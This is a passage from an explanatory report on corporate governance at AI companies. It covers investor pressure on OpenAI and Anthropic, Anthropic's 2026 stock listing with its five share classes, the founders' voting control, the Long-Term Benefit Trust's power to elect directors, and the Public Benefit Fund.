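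The two delays are evidence that a committee with a legal right to intervene will sometimes do so, even when OpenAI is competing for customers and preparing to list its shares. They are weak evidence of what would happen if an intervention cost OpenAI a lot of money, because their length is unknown and they might have cost almost nothing. Executives have no reason to resist a request that delays them by a few days. Kolter was also testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which OpenAI wanted to show that its nonprofit still had real power.

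A longer delay of an important model would be a better test, and the Foundation is now a little better prepared for one. In September 2026 it appointed to its board Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees and who can judge technical claims about a model for himself. He attends the company's board meetings only as a nonvoting observer, so he is the second Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to appoint a second such director by late October.

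### Venture investors outside the boardroom

Investors can also affect a company's choices through the other companies they fund. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it asked investors not to back five competitors, including Anthropic, Musk's xAI and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, according to press reports. Altman later said that OpenAI had told investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they took more than a passive stake in a competitor, but that it had not banned such investments outright.

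The request did not deter investors for long. Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund, which both owned OpenAI stock, invested in Anthropic's February 2026 round. By then Anthropic was too valuable for many funds to pass up, and OpenAI needed large investors too much to exclude them for backing a rival.

Funds that own shares in competing AI companies have less reason to push either of them to race. Suppose a fund owns $500 million of stock in each of two companies. One delays a model and loses 5% of its value, while the other wins most of the customers it loses and gains 3%. The fund loses $25 million on the first and makes $15 million on the second, for a net loss of $10 million. A fund that had honored OpenAI's request for exclusivity, and so held only the first, would have lost the full $25 million. Exclusivity protects a company's secrets, but it also gives investors a stronger interest in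 that company winning. However, a fund that owns shares in both companies would lose heavily if regulation slowed them both.

In August 2025, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others started Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

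Each side's political spending fits its business interests as well as its stated beliefs. Light regulation lets laboratories release products sooner. Stronger rules would mean Anthropic did not have to be cautious alone, and might burden smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply. But the spending complicates the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it had changed its RSP because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. If investors help keep regulation weak, they add to the competitive pressure that executives cite, without asking any company to break a promise.

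### Telling the explanations apart

The Pentagon dispute is the best test of investor pressure, because investors wanted a settlement and Amodei held out. He could do so partly because the investors who called him had little formal power. They had one director on the board, and Amazon's shares carried no votes. Anthropic had also just raised $30 billion, so it did not need their money that month. Their request would have been harder to refuse during a funding round.

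The dispute also shows that competition does not settle every decision, since Anthropic did not accept the work even though a competitor was willing to do it. Neither the RSP revision nor the Gulf decision can show this, because in each case Amodei's commercial interests, his investors' interests and his stated view of the risks all favored the same choice. Anthropic's leaders would probably have made both decisions even if no investor had ever called them.

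Investors may still have influenced Anthropic's decisions. The company needed tens of billions of dollars because its leaders had decided that it must stay among the most advanced laboratories, and it could raise that much only from people who expected it to stay there. Rao told the court that investors supply capital "because they believe Anthropic’s models will remain at or near the frontier." These investors don't need to object to a long pause in advance, because the executives already know that a pause would make it harder to raise the next round of funding.

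## Anthropic's stock market listing, 2026

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised more than in any of its private funding rounds. Its new shareholders had never negotiated with the company about its mission and could sell their shares at any time. To prepare for them, Anthropic planned to give Dario Amodei and his co-founders extra votes that would insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Amodei then owned only about 2% of the company.

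Ahead of its IPO, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve a plan to give its seven co-founders voting control through a special class of stock. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* likens the plan to the one at Palantir, a data analysis company whose founders also control a special class of stock.

### Five classes of stock

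Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and it offered only Class A to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | None |
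| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

Class A shares are the closest to ordinary stock, but together they never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote, no matter how many Anthropic issues (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

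Class N shares generally convert into Class A shares when a partner such as Amazon sells them to an unrelated buyer. Since the listing, such a sale only divides the same 49.9% among more shares.

The founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of every director the trust does not choose.

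*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E as giving employees a vote on specified protections. Class E has no claim on the company's money, so it is separate from the stock employees receive as pay.

In September, Anthropic combined the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, which has no expiration date. Popular AI warns against adding the trust's power to the founders' 50.1%, because the two apply to different votes. The trust chooses most of the board, while the founders decide most other stockholder votes.

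### How the founders vote their share

A majority of the seven founders directs the Class F share, so any four can cast the whole 50.1% even if the other three object. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, need two more founders to form a majority.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as Class A. For example, if one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a shareholder proposal that 70% of Class A votes support, the Class F votes also divide 70 to 30 and the proposal passes. The other shareholders therefore decide when the founders are deadlocked, although the founders' own Class A shares still count.

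Founders lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, each departure leaves the power with fewer people, and if only three founders were left, two of them could direct the 50.1%. The founders may also be able to pass on their places, because Reuters describes the minimum as applying to them "or their successors."

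Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year, as Reuters reports in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Most large American companies have moved to electing every director annually, which makes them more responsive to shareholders. On a board of seven with four trust seats, someone who bought most of the Class A stock could fill only the other three seats, and filling all three would take three annual elections if one came up each year.

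### When every other shareholder objects

Suppose Anthropic has 10 billion Class A shares, and their holders want to replace Dario Amodei as a director. If they all vote against him, they cast 10 billion votes. The Class F share then carries about 10.04 billion votes, enough for 50.1% of the total, and Amodei stays. If Anthropic issued another 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 20.08 billion votes and he would still stay.

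The founders' actual margin is wider because they also own roughly 1.66 billion Class A shares. If they vote those for Amodei too, the opposition falls to 8.34 billion of 20.04 billion votes, or about 42%. Anthropic warns public investors that their votes will rarely change the outcome of a stockholder vote.

This protects Amodei's seat on the board but not his job as chief executive, since the board appoints and dismisses whoever holds that job. The four directors chosen by the trust could outvote the other three, and neither the founders, with their 50.1%, nor the Class A holders can remove those four in an ordinary election.

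### When a founder gives shares away

The co-founders have all pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic stock. The table shows how this pledge would affect a founder with 240 million Class A shares, at the listing price of $83. The last column shows the most a founder can give away while keeping a say in the Class F vote.

| | Before giving | After giving 80% | After giving 98% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
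| Class A shares | 240 million | 48 million | 4.8 million |
| Value | $19.9 billion | $4 billion | $398 million |
| Votes within Founder LLC | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| General votes carried by Class F | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |

The founder gives up $15.9 billion of wealth but keeps the same influence over the Class F share. If all seven founders gave away 80%, they would own about 2.5% of Anthropic's outstanding stock and still control most general votes. With ordinary shares, they would have lost most of their voting power by making the same donations, a strong reason to delay giving.

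Because the founders own little stock relative to their votes, they lose less money if they delay a model out of caution. But they also lose less if they run the company badly, and shareholders cannot replace them through an ordinary vote. This is partly why large investors have opposed dual-class stock for years.

### What happened to the investors' seat

Before the listing, holders of preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. That seat no longer belongs to investors.

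| Who elects the directors | Before the listing | After the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trust | 4 | 4 |
| Common stockholders | 2 | 3, by Class A and Class F together |
| Preferred stockholders | 1 | None |

Because the Class F share decides those elections, the founders gained the seat that investors lost. In the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic named the Amodeis to two of the three seats and left the third open. An investor who fills it will still need the founders' support to be re-elected.

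The change matters most when the trust leaves one of its seats empty, as it did for months after Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026. The board then has three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, but the Amodeis needed the vote of Razavi, who answered to a different group of stockholders, to produce one. The founders now choose all three of the directors not chosen by the trust. If the tie-breaking rule is still in force, they can win a tied vote without any investor's help, which gives the trust more reason to keep its seats filled.

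The trustees had filled four of the five trustee seats by the time of the listing. The newest trustee, Christopher Stubbs, is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

Because the independent trust elects most directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company," which exempts it from some of the exchange's usual rules. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle board nominations, but Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on its nominating and governance committee.

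Anthropic also set up a board committee on safety and risk. Its members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both chosen by the trust.

### Who can overrule the trust

Stokel-Walker asks who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. The trustees cannot do so directly because, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. But the board members they appoint can, so it matters who can abolish the trust.

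Under the earlier override clause, changing the trust required the consent of both the founders and the outside preferred investors, unless holders of 85% of all voting shares supported the change. Mowshowitz reads the new terms as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. On that reading, employees have replaced the preferred investors in that role, and public shareholders can neither start nor stop an override.

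The founders cannot remove the trust alone. If they wanted to abandon safety commitments and the trust's directors resisted, they would have to persuade their staff that the trustees were wrong. Many employees joined Anthropic because of those commitments, which is partly why some investors thought Amodei could not give in to the Pentagon.

But employees are an unreliable check in a dispute over money. If the trust's directors delayed a model and Anthropic's shares fell 5% from $83, the seven founders would together lose nearly $7 billion. Other employees, who hold an average of $17 million of stock each, would lose about $850,000 apiece. The trustees, who are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company, would lose nothing. The founders and other employees, the two groups that can overrule the trust, would therefore have the most to gain from doing so.

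Employees may also side with a chief executive they know against trustees they have never met. OpenAI's staff had no votes in November 2023, so they had to threaten to leave. At Anthropic, a similar majority might be able to win by voting. That would be more orderly and would not endanger the company, but the employees would also be risking less.

Anthropic has planned for the Class T share to disappear or pass to someone else, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." If the new holder had no duty to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, but the only duty left would be the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance the mission against other interests.

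### The offering

Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on November 18, above the range of $70 to $78 it had planned, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Trading began the next day. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals in its announcement of the closing:

| | Shares | Money at $83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class A sold by Anthropic | 1,103 million | $91.6 billion |
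| Class A sold by existing holders | 24 million | $2 billion |
| Class N sold privately to seven suppliers | 313 million | $26 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

Many news reports gave a figure of $81 billion because the banks had not yet used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Existing holders sold very little, and nearly all of what they sold came from the founders, who sold about $280 million each. Venture investors therefore did not cash out in the offering, though the listing gave them a market to sell in later.

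The $1.5 trillion valuation is "fully diluted," meaning that it includes shares not yet issued that holders of options, notes and other rights could receive. The roughly 13.4 billion shares outstanding were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price. Anthropic's previous funding round, in May, had valued it at $965 billion. If the $1.5 trillion includes the money raised in the offering, the company was worth about 43% more before the offering than it had been six months earlier.

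Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the stock rose 17% on its first day to close at $97.17. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that US stock indexes hit seven-month lows the same day. Had Anthropic sold its new Class A shares at the closing price, it would have raised another $15.6 billion. On Friday the stock fell almost to its IPO price of $83 before closing a little under $89, Zinner reports, and by the following Tuesday it was at $81.91, slightly below the IPO price.

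Only about 1.44 billion Anthropic shares, or 11% of the stock outstanding, could trade in the first days of trading. These were the shares sold in the offering and the employee shares free of lock-up. Because the price was based on trading in so little of the stock, it may change as the lock-ups on staff and founders end.

### The Public Benefit Fund

In October Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its stock into a fund. The money could go to nonprofits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article in Bilanz. The Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at $83 each.

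TechCrunch calculated that charitable commitments totaled $156 billion at a share price of $95, excluding the founders' own pledges. The fund accounts for about half of that total.

Shareholders bear the cost in proportion to their stakes. If Anthropic issued new shares for the fund, someone who would otherwise have owned $4 million of stock gave up about $200,000 of it. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to make a gift of this size than directors of an ordinary corporation.

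Anthropic's fund owns a twentieth of the company and has no votes, so it does not make Anthropic more careful as a mission guardian might. The OpenAI Foundation, by comparison, owns roughly a fifth of OpenAI and appoints its directors. Anthropic's fund also ties more charitable money to the share price. If a delay lowered the price by 5% from $83, the fund would lose about $3.5 billion, which gives its future recipients a reason to hope the delay is short.

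### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic warned in its filing that its structure might lead to decisions that hurt investors financially, in the short or long term, and so lower the value of Class A stock. Because the warning covered the long term, it meant that investors might never recover some of the money, whereas the usual argument is that patience eventually pays off.

Anthropic also gave examples of restraint. It had limited who could use Mythos Preview, a model especially powerful for cybersecurity. It had chosen not to build image and video generators, which it considered commercially attractive, so that it could use its computers for research and safety. The second example is ambiguous, because a company short of computing power might skip a side business for commercial reasons too.

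Companies fill their prospectuses with warnings partly because shareholders find it harder to sue over disclosed risks, so the passage is weak evidence that Anthropic expects to make large sacrifices. Mowshowitz reads the rest of the filing as playing down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible.

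He also says Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that the company told investors it would lose to competitors without this. If so, investors were buying shares in a company that expected to speed up a process that many of its employees had asked governments to prepare to slow down.

Anthropic's amended filing in early November added text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The filing also disclosed commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing and a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, after a second-quarter profit of $974 million. About two weeks later, investors paid more than the planned price range for the shares.

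### Does the mission make the shares cheaper?

Before the filing, some analysts expected Anthropic's governance to affect its price. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, scored that governance 8 and expected the filing to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range for anything it rated. The firm did not yet know whether the founders would get special voting rights or whether the trust would keep its status.

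Investors were willing to pay a great deal, $83 a share, for a company with a mission guardian, special votes for its founders and an explicit warning about returns. That price does not show whether these features lowered Anthropic's value. If they lowered it by 10%, the company would have been worth about $1.67 trillion without them, and the shares could still have sold above the planned range of $70 to $78. Anthropic had also published its structure before it set the price, so the range could already have included any discount. The higher price shows only that demand was stronger than Anthropic and its banks had expected.

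In the private sale, Google, Nvidia and the other suppliers paid $83 a share for nonvoting Class N stock, the same price the public paid for voting Class A stock. This suggests that a Class A vote was worth very little, as one would expect when the founders always have 50.1% of the votes. But the suppliers had business reasons to invest, and their shares generally gain a vote when they sell them to an unrelated buyer, so they may not have minded lacking one.

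Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has collected data on many more companies. In 2025, 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg reports that, in Ritter's data, technology companies that went public since 1980 with several classes of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points.

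These figures make it hard to argue that founder control usually ruins a company. But founders of very promising companies can insist on special votes, while founders of weaker ones have to accept what investors offer, so companies with several share classes may have done better because they were more promising to begin with. The returns are also measured from the offering or soon after, so they could be high because investors who distrusted founder control paid less at the start and later buyers who came to trust the founders pushed the price up. Most of the founders in the data also ran companies where no trust chose a majority of the directors.

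Other listed public benefit corporations offer more relevant evidence, but much less of it. The shoe company Allbirds listed in 2021 at $15 a share. Its shares almost doubled on the first day, then lost more than 90% of their value. The egg producer Vital Farms listed in 2020 at $22 a share and traded well above that five years later. Demand for wool sneakers and eggs explains these results better than the companies' legal form does.

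Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, is a better comparison because it was already listed when it became a PBC in 2021. Its shareholders approved the change overwhelmingly, so they evidently did not expect to lose much. However, Veeva's stated benefits are making its customers' industries more productive and creating good jobs, goals that rarely require it to turn down money, whereas Anthropic's mission might require it to hold back its most valuable product. According to Reuters, Anthropic's expected valuation made it the most valuable PBC in the world, so there is no PBC of similar size to compare it with.

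Comparing Anthropic with other AI companies doesn't solve the problem, because the leading companies all say they will benefit humanity (Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). A mission can also add to a company's value by attracting staff and customers, as seems to have happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Any effect on the share price would reflect these gains minus the expected cost of caution.

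We would learn more from a surprise, such as the trust's directors delaying a major model. If the shares then fell 5%, about $55 billion at the offering price, we would have some idea of what investors thought the delay cost. But investors might be reacting to the danger that had worried the directors rather than the delay.

### Protection from which shareholders?

The case for the founders' control is that public investors can be impatient. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) says Anthropic will probably spend its first years as a listed company asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars. A fund that wants higher profits this year cannot vote out the founders for delaying a model, and a competitor cannot take over the company by buying its shares. The founders have worked together for more than five years,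 and because they vote as a group, no one founder has the control that Elon Musk has at SpaceX.

But shareholders sometimes want more caution. Reuters compares Anthropic with Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg's special shares also give him control. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue. If a pension fund that owned Anthropic stock proposed stronger safety testing, the founders could also vote the proposal down, as easily as they could a demand for faster releases.

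Popular AI makes a similar point about Claude's users. The structure may protect long-term research, but a small group's judgments about safety and acceptable use could shape the product for years. Buying shares would give users no real say in those judgments.

Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery." Special shares determine who makes a decision but do not help outsiders find out whether it served the mission. A shareholder with $2 million of stock can now sue the directors for failing to balance the company's interests, but would need evidence from inside the company. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to keep its commitment to host outside evaluators, whose reports could supply some of that evidence.

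In earlier work, Jesse Fried and his co-author favored an override clause because guardians who answer to nobody might sacrifice investors' money without advancing the mission. After the listing, public investors apparently have to rely on the founders and employees to use the override for them. Because those groups own a great deal of stock, they would probably act against trustees who were destroying the company. They would have less reason to act against founders doing the same, and outside shareholders could not act without them.

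The trust is the only body that can restrain the founders from inside the company. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterward. The trustees who take over will have been chosen by earlier trustees, starting with the five whom Anthropic's own board picked in 2023.
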